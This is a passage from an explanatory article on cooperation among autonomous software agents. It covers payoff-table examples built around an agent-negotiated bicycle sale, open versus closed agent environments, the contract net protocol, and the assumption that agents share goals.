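# Cooperation among autonomous software agents in open and closed environments

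## Agents, their owners and the ways they interact

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, without step-by-step human direction. When agents that act for different people or firms meet, they may help one another, ignore one another or take advantage of one another. Researchers who study cooperation among software agents try to determine which of these happens and why. They draw largely on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on distributed artificial intelligence, the branch of computer science that deals with groups of interacting programs. The question has become practical because language-model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions, now shop, bargain and post for ordinary customers.

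Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified market that the AI company set up among 69 of its employees in San Francisco, with software agents trading for them. One employee's agent announced that it was looking for any kind of bicycle and could spend up to $100. Another employee's agent asked around $75 for a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed repair. The buyer's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. Both employees had told an interviewing program beforehand what to buy or sell and in what style to negotiate, and after that no human steered or approved a deal. In the run of the market that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

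### What an agent is and who stands behind it

In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) gave what became the standard definition of an agent. An agent is autonomous, meaning that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions. It has the social ability to interact with other agents, reacts in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal. Both bicycle agents meet this definition. Wooldridge and Jennings list honesty, rationality and benevolence (the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and so do what others ask of them) as attributes an agent may or may not have, so a program can be an agent without being helpful to other agents.

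Definitions for current products are stricter. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent products, including only those that can change things in the world through software tools, make at least three tool calls on their own and work from an under-specified instruction. They add that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention. The same caution applies to programs that negotiate with each other.

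An agent involves several parties, whose interests can differ. The owner is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In the bicycle sale, the owners were the employee buying the bicycle and the employee selling it. The developer built the model that makes the agent's decisions. The platform operator runs the place where agents meet and can set rules there or exclude agents. Anthropic was both developer and platform operator in the bicycle sale, a simpler arrangement than most. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on models from just three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so another firm often builds the agent around the developer's model and supplies it to the owner. For instance, a company that automates its sales with an agent from the software firm HubSpot owns an agent that HubSpot designed around an OpenAI model.

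Usage varies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people responsible for them, uses "operator" for whoever builds and deploys the agent, a different party from the platform operator. According to the paper, the firm hosting the model sees the calls to the model but none of the agent's outward actions, while someone at the receiving end sees the actions but cannot tell which account is behind them. Agents can also use other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. If the buyer's agent asked a second agent to value the bicycle, the buyer's agent would be the second agent's user, but the owner at the head of the chain would still be the employee.

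In 2026 a US appeals court considered whether an agent's user or its developer had accessed a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser assistant that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's own account. Amazon sued under two anti-hacking statutes and won a preliminary injunction in March, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the customer had "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not. The decision depended largely on the assistant's design. It sent screenshots from the customer's machine to Perplexity and received instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. The ruling is narrow. It concerns the likely outcome on a preliminary record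 and leaves claims for breach of contract open. The court also noted that the answer might differ for an agent with more autonomy or a more direct link to the website.

On platforms built only for agents, identifying an agent's owner and developer may not be enough to assign responsibility for its conduct. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing blame for what AI systems do, points out that an agent on such a platform may absorb strategies from thousands of others, so that no single person's choices explain its behavior. The paper would add the platform operator to the chain of responsibility, because letting agents mix without moderation is itself a decision about safety.

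### Coordination, cooperation and competition

Two agents that have found each other can face different kinds of problems, and the sale of one bicycle can produce all the basic ones. Game theorists describe these problems with payoff tables. In the tables below, which use invented numbers, the rows show the choices of the seller's agent and the columns show those of the buyer's agent. Each cell gives the seller's payoff first and the buyer's second.

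In a coordination problem, both sides want the same outcome but reach it only if their choices match. Suppose the agents have settled on $65 and a handover on Saturday. Each can keep the appointment or take a safe substitute today. The seller can accept a dealer's offer, and the buyer can buy a cheap scooter. The appointment is worth 4 to each side if both keep it and nothing to one that turns up alone. The substitute is worth 3 whatever the other side does. This game is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can catch a hare alone.

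| Seller's agent (rows), buyer's agent (columns) | Keep the appointment | Take the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the appointment | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Take the substitute | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

An agent's best choice here depends on its partner. Taking the substitute yields 3 whatever the partner does, while keeping the appointment yields 4 if the partner also keeps it and 0 otherwise. Both keeping the appointment and both taking the substitute are therefore Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The first is better for both agents, but each needs to be fairly sure of its partner before aiming for it. If *p* is the chance that the partner turns up, keeping the appointment yields 4*p* on average, which exceeds 3 only when *p* is above three-quarters. A believable message from the partner can give the agent that confidence.

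Cooperation requires more, because each side bears a cost or a risk for a joint gain. Suppose the seller's agent has promised to order a new latch, and the buyer's agent has promised to pay for the van that collects the bicycle. The sale itself is worth 1 to each owner. Keeping a promise costs an owner 1 and is worth 2 to the other owner. If both agents keep their promises, each owner ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If only one does, its owner ends with 1 − 1 = 0 and the other owner with 1 + 2 = 3. If both break their promises, each owner ends with 1. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

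| Seller's agent (rows), buyer's agent (columns) | Keep the promise | Break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Break the promise | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller's agent does better by breaking its promise whatever the buyer's agent does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the buyer's agent keeps its promise and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. One choice dominates another if it gives a better result whatever the other side does. Breaking the promise dominates keeping it for both agents, so in the only Nash equilibrium both break their promises and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both kept them. Messages no longer help, since an agent still gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that its partner will keep its own.

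A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Research on self-interested agents, which help others only when that serves their own owners, looks for mechanisms that remove this temptation. A simple one is a deposit from which the platform operator can take fines. If the operator fines an agent 2 for breaking its promise to a partner that kept its own, the 3s in the table become 1s. Keeping the promise is then the best reply to a partner that does the same, but breaking it is still the best reply to a partner that breaks its own. The fine has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each agent still needs some assurance that the other will keep its promise.

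The price is a matter for competition, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Take the sale as certain, and suppose a platform rule sets the price at $65 unless exactly one agent gives way, in which case the other gets the price it asked for, $75 or $55. Measured in dollars from $65, the payoffs are these:

| Seller's agent (rows), buyer's agent (columns) | Hold firm | Give way |
|---|---|---|
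| Hold firm | 0, 0 | +10, −10 |
| Give way | −10, +10 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is called a zero-sum game. Holding firm dominates for both agents, as breaking promises did earlier, but this time no other cell is better for both than the equilibrium, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating.

Anthropic's market gives an idea of how much owners can gain or lose when their agents compete over price. The company ran four copies of the market at once, and in two of them a smaller model represented some of the employees. When the smaller model was the seller, the same bicycle went to the same buyer for $38, which was $27 less than when the larger model sold it. That difference was extreme. Across all items that sold at least twice, the larger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller, against a median price of $12. Haggling is also seldom purely competitive,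 because two agents that both hold firm may lose the sale. If the bicycle really was worth $100 to the buyer, any price between the seller's minimum and $100 left both owners better off than no deal, so the agents had a common interest in agreeing even while they competed over the price.

### Whether accidental help is cooperation

Researchers have long disagreed about what must be true of agents for their behaviour to count as cooperation. Payoff tables show what is at stake between two agents, but they do not settle this question. *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin, Jennings and Norman, 1997) records a panel discussion in which Franklin, Doran and Norman offered progressively narrower definitions.

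Franklin sorts groups of agents by their agendas. In an independent system, each agent follows its own agenda regardless of the others. If the agendas are also unrelated, as when one program filters email and another gathers information on the web, the agents do not cooperate. But independent agents can cooperate without intending to. Franklin's example is a group of robots that together gather up pucks, although each robot only drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, then backs off and heads another way. In cooperative systems, each agent's agenda includes working with others. Some of these agents cooperate silently, by watching and reacting, as lionesses do on a hunt. Others communicate, either to plan together or to negotiate, which Franklin treats as joint planning with some competition added. The bicycle agents belong in this last group.

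Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein argued in *Cooperation without Communication* (1984) that agents which know the payoff table can often cooperate without exchanging messages. For example, an agent that sees its counterpart has a dominant choice can plan on the counterpart taking it. They also argued that in the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that decide by the same procedure and face a symmetric table will make the same choice. Only the outcomes 2, 2 and 1, 1 can then occur, and a procedure designed for good results would select 2, 2. The assumption of a shared procedure is the weak point, because agents built separately for different owners have no particular reason to share one, and even two copies of one language model, like the pair that settled on $65, start from different instructions.

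Doran defines cooperation only in terms of actions and goals. Agents cooperate when they share a goal that none could reach alone and their actions tend to achieve it, as when two robots carry a large object. They also cooperate when their actions serve other agents' goals as well as their own. The goals may be implicit, and the agents need not intend to cooperate. The bicycle sale meets the second condition. Doran also lists ways cooperation can fail, which apply to haggling. The seller's minimum may be above the buyer's maximum, leaving no possible deal. A deal may be possible, but neither agent has the information to find it. The agents may have the information but follow procedures that never lead to an agreement. Or they may agree only after bargaining that took more effort than the bicycle was worth.

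According to Norman, agents cooperate only if they intend to act together, for a common purpose and a common benefit. Two people who paint the same house without knowing about each other share a purpose but do not cooperate. A contract is not enough either. An agent that is designing a computer network may pay another to survey the site, and both gain, but the surveyor wants the fee and has no stake in the network. By that reasoning, the bicycle sale is not cooperation, although it would be if both agents served one company and shared its goals. Two airlines that agree to combine their routes do cooperate by his definition, but a third airline loses revenue as a result, which raises the problem of collusion.

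Agents can also help each other by accident. Suppose the seller's agent cuts the price of anything unsold every Friday evening, because its owner is about to move house, and the buyer's agent looks for bargains at the same hour, because computing time is cheap then. Neither program contains any representation of the other, but the bicycle is sold and both owners gain. Franklin would class this as emergent cooperation, and it meets Doran's second condition. Norman would not call it cooperation. In his similar example, a lorry moves over as a car comes up behind, which looks obliging to the car's driver, but the lorry driver may just be heading for an exit.

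Norman has a point, because a definition that ignores what goes on inside an agent includes a great deal. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the remark that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent, which transmits current whenever it believes that someone wants it. But intention is hard to test for in software, because nobody can determine it from a program's behaviour, least of all when the program runs on a language model. The payoff tables suggest a more practical way to tell cooperation from accidental help, which is to change the incentives and see whether the help continues. Each of the Friday agents does what suits its own owner anyway and gives nothing up, so the help would end as soon as either schedule changed. An agent that keeps a promise in the prisoner's dilemma does give something up, so it is responding to more than the immediate payoff. Accidental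 help is still a joint gain, but it gives neither owner a reason to expect more of it.

### From one designer to many owners

The same difficulty arises for whole systems. In *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994), Durfee and Rosenschein observed that you cannot tell whether agents are a team or have separate interests just by watching them, because teammates also distract one another and act in conflicting ways. To classify the system, you have to know who built the agents and for what purpose.

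In early work, one designer usually built all the agents. Researchers in distributed problem solving took a task too large or too scattered for one computer and divided it among several. In the Contract Net, a scheme from around 1980, one agent announces a task, others reply with honest estimates of how well they could do it, and the best bidder gets the job. No payment changes hands, and no agent needs a reason to take on another's work. Such an agent would give the bicycle to whoever could make best use of it, without mentioning a price. In the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, sensing stations combined their local traffic maps into one, and researchers judged the system mainly by how quickly it produced a correct map when messages went missing or stations failed.

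A second line of work dropped the assumption that agents do as they are told. Economists and game theorists had long studied individuals whom nobody can program. Researchers on what they called multi-agent systems borrowed the premise that each agent maximises its own payoff, and asked under what conditions such agents would tell the truth and keep agreements. Durfee and Rosenschein recommended the older techniques for managing a computer network whose software is all under one designer's control. They saw more promise in the newer techniques for open systems whose agents share no well-defined protocols.

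Agents that could act for the general public took longer to arrive. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their 1995 survey with a fictional digital assistant that looks up the cheapest way to travel to a conference, but they did not claim that anything so sophisticated would exist soon. Language models have since made agents general enough to deal with strangers in ordinary English. Anthropic's market did not prescribe the form of an offer or a reply, and the buyer's agent handled its side of the bicycle sale in the voice of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its owner had asked. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 24 of the 30 products came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025.

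In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an agent that books flights and makes purchases with its owner's credit card. A month later, Muse accounted for 72% of daily requests from AI agents, most of them to product and search pages, according to figures from the security firm HUMAN cited in *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026). Walmart encourages visits from AI agents, but Amazon called Muse a safety risk and barred it from shopping on its site (Fielding, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, 21 September 2026). Mousicos suggests that Amazon may have done so partly because it has shopping agents of its own.

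## What makes an environment open or closed

An environment is the place where agents meet and the rules that apply there. These rules vary, so the same shopping agent can be welcome in one shop and barred from another. In a closed environment, a single party controls which agents enter and what they may do. In an open environment, agents of any owner and design can enter and leave, and no party controls them all.

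Many places where agents now meet fit neither definition. For example, a social network for agents may let anyone's agent join but belong to one company that can delete any agent. It is more useful to ask several narrower questions about such a place, because each answer determines whether a particular way of producing cooperation will work there.

### Where the idea of an open system came from

The idea of an open environment goes back to Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hewitt and de Jong (1982), in *Open Systems*, predicted that computer applications would consist of subsystems that different people had developed independently, because they competed, had different goals and responsibilities, or worked in different places. These subsystems would keep changing and would share only the ability to communicate, with no common store of objects.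 Hewitt (1987), in *Offices are Open Systems*, applied the idea to office work, so from early on a system could count as open even inside one organisation.

Miller and Drexler put more weight on ownership. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), they described open systems as evolving software that is spread across many computers and serves owners with different goals. *Specifying and Executing Open Multi-agent Systems*, a later book chapter, adds that nobody can predict how an agent in such a system will behave. It may break the rules to benefit its owner or because of a bug.

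*Supporting cooperation and coordination in open multi-agent systems* (Franks, 2013) lists four properties one can assume when agents join and leave freely. There is no central authority. All agents have the same level of authority. They may have different owners and designers, and therefore conflicting intentions and unequal abilities. Each agent can interact only with those it is connected to, in a network with a complex shape. As a result, nobody can order the agents to cooperate, and any mechanism has to work even if some agents ignore it. The fourth property also weakens the second, since an agent with many connections can have far more influence than its formal authority suggests.

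The four properties do not always occur together. Franks gives social networking as an example of an open system, but a company usually runs a social network and can suspend its members, so it combines free entry with a central authority. Weyns, Michel and colleagues (2014), in *Agent Environments for Multi-Agent Systems*, found no settled definition of "open" in the literature. Some authors call software open if others can extend it, some if its management is decentralised, and some if it can cope with members that come and go.

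### Five questions about an environment

People usually call an environment open or closed according to who may enter, which is often a matter of degree. On ClawHub, a marketplace for add-on agent skills, anyone who had held an account on the code-sharing site GitHub for more than a week could publish. Skills could still be removed later. According to *Governance by Design* (2026), publishers had posted over 10,700 skills by March 2026, but only about 3,500 were active after a clean-up.

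Openness also depends on how agents enter and leave. Weyns and colleagues cite a scale with three levels. At the lowest, someone has to halt the system to add an agent. At the next, agents can join while the system runs, but the others receive notice or have a list of possible newcomers in advance. At the highest, agents come and go without a general announcement. Franks points out that identity is then hard to establish, and an agent that can leave and return under a new name has little incentive to maintain a good record.

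A second question is who designed the agents and who owns them. In Anthropic's staff market, one company had built all the models, but each agent acted for a different employee. Ownership determines whose interests an agent serves, while design affects how predictable it is and which mistakes it shares with others. Separately designed agents can also share mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

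Environments also differ in who sets the rules, which may concern the form of messages or the conduct of agents. Two widely used protocols cover form: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. A neutral industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, coordinates this work to keep vendors from building incompatible systems. But Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that trust is much harder to standardise than the way a tool presents itself, which is easy. A description of what a tool does cannot establish that an agent has permission to use it. Agents using A2A also keep their plans and instructions private, which suits competing firms but makes it harder to check what went wrong. Two bicycle agents could use such a protocol to agree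 on a price of $65, but the protocol would give neither of them a reason to honour it.

Someone may also be able to punish agents that misbehave, and this need not be whoever sets the rules or controls entry. A court can order an agent's owner to pay damages even if it has no say over which agents a platform admits. Punishing the agent itself achieves little because, as Reid and colleagues note, agents' identities are short-lived, and dismissal and legal liability do not deter them as they deter employees. A penalty has to affect something the owner values, such as money, an account or a reputation.

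Finally, openness depends on whether an agent may talk to any other agent it can find. This is separate from entry, because an agent's own provider may limit its contacts.

### Walled gardens, webs and sandboxes

In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) imagine a market in which every customer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. Communication between the two is unscripted if the agents can put any request or offer into words, instead of filling in a form. It is unrestricted if each agent may deal with any other. Language models and common protocols make unscripted communication possible, but whether it will also be unrestricted depends on the firms that provide the agents.

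Rothschild and colleagues use the term "agentic walled garden" for a closed environment in which a firm restricts which outside agents its users' agents may deal with. Meta took an early step in that direction in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of Meta's platforms could reach. The alternative is a "web of agents", in which customers and businesses manage their own agents and any agent can transact with any other, much as any browser can open any website. The firm that runs a walled garden can screen out fraudulent agents, but it can also take a large share of the profits. Members of a web of agents have to agree on standards and find their own ways to establish trust.

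In this scheme, the restriction comes mainly from the firm that provides the assistant, whereas Amazon's ban on Muse came from the shop's side. A web of agents needs the consent of both sides, and Rothschild and colleagues foresaw one reason shops might refuse. Assistants that click through a website as a person would may antagonise businesses that depend on advertising, because agents do not look at advertisements the way people do.

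Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify whole economies of agents, partly out of concern that a crisis among agents could spread to everyone else. They use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents transact with one another, and they describe each such economy along two dimensions. One is its origin. Somebody builds an intentional economy for a purpose, such as safe experiments, whereas an emergent one arises as a side effect of many people adopting agents. The other dimension is permeability, the extent to which events inside the economy affect the human economy outside and the other way round. Examples of the four combinations might be:

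| | Impermeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A test market that uses play money | A staff market in which agents sell real belongings |
| Emergent | Agents that trade only with one another, because dealing with people is impractical | Agents such as Muse that buy from ordinary shops |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable agent economy unless people take steps to prevent it. In the extreme case, agents would take part directly in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a warning. In that sudden market collapse, automated trading probably played the main part. Designers could reduce such risks by giving agents their own currency and supervising its exchange for ordinary money, but not eliminate them, because a perfectly sealed economy would be useless to anyone outside it.

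A platform operator can decide whom to admit, but no single party decides how permeable an economy is. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property, which people can change only by acting together. An older example comes from online games, where some players began selling virtual goods, useful only inside the game, for real money on eBay. According to *Open at the Top; Open at the Bottom* (2006), some game companies discouraged these sales, while others tolerated them because they saw that they could not practically close off their virtual worlds. A company could therefore control every account in its game and still have a permeable economy.

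Permeability affects how much harm a failure of cooperation does. An agent that takes payment for a bicycle and never delivers it defrauds someone if the market is permeable, whereas in a sealed experiment the same failure is a useful finding.

### Controlled entry, common ownership and shared goals

Reid and colleagues offer a simpler scheme, which sorts systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules. In an open environment, no central body governs, and agents initially distrust one another. The scheme helps a firm see how far its control extends, but it does not show whether the agents have the same goals, which governance alone does not determine.

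In early systems, one designer controlled entry, owned all the agents and gave them a shared goal. These three conditions are separate, though they are easy to treat as one when they occur together. The promises about the latch and the van illustrate the difference. Each agent gets 2 if both keep their promises and 1 if both break them. If only one breaks its promise, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

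If a platform operator only controls entry, the payoffs stay the same and breaking the promise still dominates. Controlling entry helps if the operator also expels agents that break promises, and if expulsion costs their owners more than the agents gain. An agent gains 1 by breaking its promise, so its owner must stand to lose future business worth more than 1. If the agent can return under a new name, its owner loses only the cost of returning, and a new account that costs 0.5 would not deter the agent from breaking its promise.

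Now suppose that one firm owns both agents. The firm cares about the total payoff, which is 4 if both agents keep their promises, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so it wants both promises kept. But if it has told each agent to do the best for its own department, the agents face the same table as before and both break their promises. The dilemma disappears only when each agent pursues the total, a goal the firm can set because it owns both. Keeping a promise then raises the total from 3 to 4 if the other agent keeps its own, and from 2 to 3 if it doesn't.

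Sometimes an owner has a reason to let programs trade instead of instructing them directly. Miller and Drexler proposed that programs should buy and sell processor time and storage from one another. Even if one user owned all the machines and programs, so that no money left the system, each program could use prices to judge how much the others needed a resource. Following the economist Ronald Coase, they also explained why firms make little use of markets internally. Negotiation, accounting and building trust all have costs, and a manager can avoid much of them by giving an instruction.

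Agents with different owners can also share goals. Weyns and colleagues describe a network that connects different hospitals' record systems. Agents use it to find a patient's data wherever it is stored and to pass on updates. The hospitals are separate organisations and may compete in other respects, but each presumably wants the patient's records to be complete.

### Five hard cases

The ways to produce cooperation vary with how open the environment is. The table below covers three: exclusion, which keeps an agent out or removes it; identity checks, which establish who is behind it; and enforceable contracts, which make its owner liable for a broken agreement.

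| Environment | Entry, owners and goals | Exclusion | Identity checks | Enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's own team of agents | Controlled entry, one owner, shared goals if the firm sets them | Available: the firm can switch off any agent | Available: the firm knows every agent | Not available between the agents: the firm gives instructions instead |
| Staff-only marketplace | Controlled entry, a different owner for each agent, conflicting goals on price | Available | Available: the employer has a staff list | Available: the employer can hold owners to their agents' deals |
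| Shop visited by customers' agents | Partly controlled entry, different owners, partly conflicting goals | Partly available: the shop must first recognise the agent | Available for the customer, often not for the agent | Available for the sale, but not against a developer that has agreed to nothing |
| Agent social network with free sign-up and one operator | Free entry, many owners, unknown goals | Available after entry, but a banned owner may return | Weak, unless the operator adds them | Mostly not available: the operator's terms do not make agents keep promises to one another |
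| Public blockchain | Free entry, many owners, unknown goals | Not available for the blockchain as a whole | Not available by default, though agents can carry credentials | Available and automatic, but only for what the blockchain records |

The firm with its own team has the most control and the least need to deter cheating, but it still has to prevent misunderstandings. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes on the request without a departure city or a class of travel. A booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Both agents are trying to help, so a contract or the threat of expulsion would not prevent the mistake. They need a form with required fields, so that the booking agent stops and asks when one is empty.

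In a staff-only marketplace such as Anthropic's, the employer has almost as much control over entry, but each agent tries to get a better price at a colleague's expense. The employer can limit each person to one agent, which prevents a Sybil attack, where one party poses as many agents. It can also trace a broken deal to an employee. These powers make bargains easier to enforce, but the buyer and seller still want different prices.

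A firm may not realise that agents are using its system. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm can build a system for human customers and classify it as entirely under its own control, but this classification becomes wrong as soon as a customer sends an agent, because the firm's own agents are then dealing with one that it does not govern. Checking the customer's account does not solve the problem, because the account is genuine. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that an agent inside a customer's account may be acting as the customer's representative, and so differs from an outside app that asks the platform for access. If so, a firm that excludes the agent is also deciding how customers may use their own accounts. Under the law of sale, the firm can still hold the customer to a purchase made by an agent, as long as the customer authorised the agent to buy.

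The agent social network looks like the most open of the five, since anyone's agent can join, but its operator can rewrite the rules for every agent on it. Meta bought one such network, Moltbook, in March 2026. *Governance by Design* treats the purchase as evidence of a general weakness, that agent societies spanning the whole internet depend on privately owned platforms. The operator's power is also of limited use for cooperation. The operator can delete an agent that cheats another, but with free sign-up the agent's owner can create a replacement. The operator may also never learn that an agent broke a promise it made in a private message.

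A public blockchain is the only one of the five that fully meets the definition of an open environment. It is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, so that no single party can alter it or decide who uses it. An agent can create as many accounts as it likes. Tomašev and colleagues describe identifiers that an agent can derive from a cryptographic key without registering anywhere. Such an identifier proves that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who the holder is or how many other keys the holder has. To prevent Sybil attacks, a service can require proof that a unique human stands behind each account, for instance through an iris scan. This restores an identity check for that service, but the blockchain itself stays open to everyone.

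The blockchain has an advantage over the other four in contracts. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. Each agent can pay a deposit into it, and the program transfers an agent's deposit if that agent's side of the deal fails. Miller and Drexler anticipated this in 1988, noting that software can make a rule impossible to break, whereas the law can only penalise those who break it. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for markets among agents, proposes such deposits for services like tax and clinical triage, where providers could lose money if their work was wrong.

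The program can act only on what the blockchain records. *SYLVA* acknowledges that participants could secretly resell services outside the system, and that its records would not stop them. In the bicycle sale, a smart contract could hold the buyer's $65 and release it on a signal that the new latch was in place, but it could not inspect the latch. The two owners would have to agree on someone to inspect it, and both agents would have to trust that person's report.

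## The assumption that agents share goals

Deposits, inspectors and the threat of expulsion would be unnecessary if agents wanted the same thing. An agent that cared about the finished bicycle would order the latch without a contract, and nobody would need to check its report that the latch was in place. Much early research assumed that agents shared goals in this way. In 1985 Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth named this the benevolent agent assumption, under which agents have common or non-conflicting goals and therefore help one another freely. They questioned it because in practice many agents have goals of their own.

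The assumption that agents share goals suits some systems and fails badly in others. It also has a new basis, because developers now train language models to be considerate, and agents for many owners run on the same models.

### Two meanings of benevolence

In *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, Mohamed and Huhns found that researchers used "benevolent" in two ways. Rosenschein and Genesereth meant that agents' goals were compatible. Others, including Nicholas Jennings and Michael Wooldridge, meant that an agent grants every request for help. In one version, such an agent takes on any goal it can achieve, first come, first served.

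An agent can grant every request without sharing the requester's goals, and vice versa. An agent that was selling a bicycle and granted every request would sell it for $5 to the first agent that asked, even if its owner wanted $75 and the two owners' goals conflicted. Two agents of one delivery firm may share the goal of delivering every parcel by noon, and one may still serve that goal by refusing to lend the other a van because its own parcels are more urgent.

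Granting every request is the riskier property among strangers, since anyone could use up an agent's time or its owner's money. Mark d'Inverno, Michael Luck and Wooldridge considered it reasonable for many systems that solve a single problem together, but not for most settings with several agents. They also argued that an agent that always tries to do what others ask is not autonomous. Mohamed and Huhns reply that help can be voluntary, as when a driver stops to move a mattress off the road without being asked. Their reply answers the objection about autonomy only for agents that choose when to help.

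In Mohamed and Huhns's simulation of this road, moving a mattress takes a car 10 ticks by default, and driving around it takes 5. The helpful car therefore loses 5 ticks, while each car behind it saves 5, so the group saves time overall once two more cars have passed. A car stops helping when it is about to miss its own time limit. Mohamed and Huhns call such behaviour rational because every member benefits in the long run from a society that works well. But a driver benefits even more if somebody else moves the mattress, which makes the road a social dilemma. They accept that helping can do harm when only a few agents are willing to do it, and that a business agent seeking the best deal on a contract will not help its competitors.

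Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist, distinguished three reasons why an agent might adopt another's goal. In terminal adoption, the agent helps without seeking any advantage. In instrumental adoption, it helps for its own benefit, as a farmer feeds chickens in order to eat them. In cooperative adoption, it already shares the goal. The benevolent agent assumption relies on the goal being shared. Contracts, fines and reputations give agents instrumental reasons to help, so they can produce help between agents that have no goal in common.

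### How the contract net works

The contract net is an example of how agents can help one another when they share goals. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of processors, none of which has enough information to solve the whole problem. A processor with a task has to find a suitable idle processor to carry it out. The two then act as manager and contractor, for that task only. A contractor can also split up its task and become a manager itself.

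Smith's example is a network that maintains a map of vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its processors have plenty of computing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but can do little with the data. The two kinds find each other in four steps.

1. Announcement. Processor 25 broadcasts a message that it needs sensor data. The message gives its position, limits bidding to processors that have a sensor and are in the same area, specifies what a bid should contain, and sets a deadline.
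2. Bids. Each sensor processor ranks the announcements it has received by its distance from the manager. It waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline, in case a closer one turns up, and then bids. Processor 42 sends its position and a list of its three sensors.
3. Award. The manager chooses a group of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Processor 42 wins a contract to supply data from two of its three.
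4. Report. The contractor sends its results, either in instalments or all at once. The manager can end the contract early, and if the contractor breaks down, it can announce the task again.

A manager prefers contractors spread over its area, while a sensor processor prefers a nearby manager, to avoid communication problems. Smith counts the ability to handle such differences as an advantage of the scheme. However, the differences are about means rather than goals, because both preferences help produce the map.

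A processor in the contract net does not have to accept every task. It chooses which tasks to bid on, and if a manager sends it a contract directly, without a round of bids, it can refuse and give a reason. The contract net therefore requires agents to have compatible goals, but not to grant every request.

### What a false bid does

Bids in the contract net are binding, so a processor that wins several contracts at once has to queue them and carry them all out. But Smith describes no step for checking whether a bid is true. A traffic network with a single owner hardly needs such a check, since no processor gains by misreporting its sensors.

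When agents have separate owners, they may have reason to bid dishonestly. Suppose an agent announces the job of collecting the bicycle, and two delivery agents are free. The job would cost the first delivery agent's owner $30 in fuel and time, and the second's $40. If both agents report their costs honestly, the first gets the job. But if the winner receives no payment, as in Smith's scheme, each owner would rather the other did the work. If the first agent therefore reports a cost of $50 and the second reports honestly, the second wins and the job costs $10 more than necessary. If both exaggerate, the job goes to whichever reports the lower cost, and the bids no longer show who should do it.

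Payment gives bidders a different reason to misstate their costs. If the winner receives the amount of its bid, the first agent will bid as high as it can while still undercutting its rival. But if it wrongly guesses that the rival's cost is $45 and bids $44, a rival that bids its true cost of $40 wins, and the job again costs $10 more than it needed to. If nobody can check the work, an agent may also bid too low and then do the job badly. Incentive contracts, which tie payment to results, can discourage this, but Smith's network did not include them.

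Other messages in the protocol are just as easy to falsify. A manager that has received no bids can ask the other processors to reply at once if they are busy, ineligible or ranking the task low. If they all reply that they are busy, the manager can wait and announce the task again later. If they are ineligible, it can relax its requirements. An idle agent that claims to be busy therefore avoids the work and leaves the manager waiting for help that is already available.

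### The argument for assuming shared goals

Since honest bids depend on shared goals, it matters when designers can count on them. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. One designer builds all the agents.
2. The designer has one objective, which is for the whole system to solve its problem as well as possible.
3. The designer can build every agent to pursue that objective.
4. An agent that pursues it has no reason to withhold help that would advance it.

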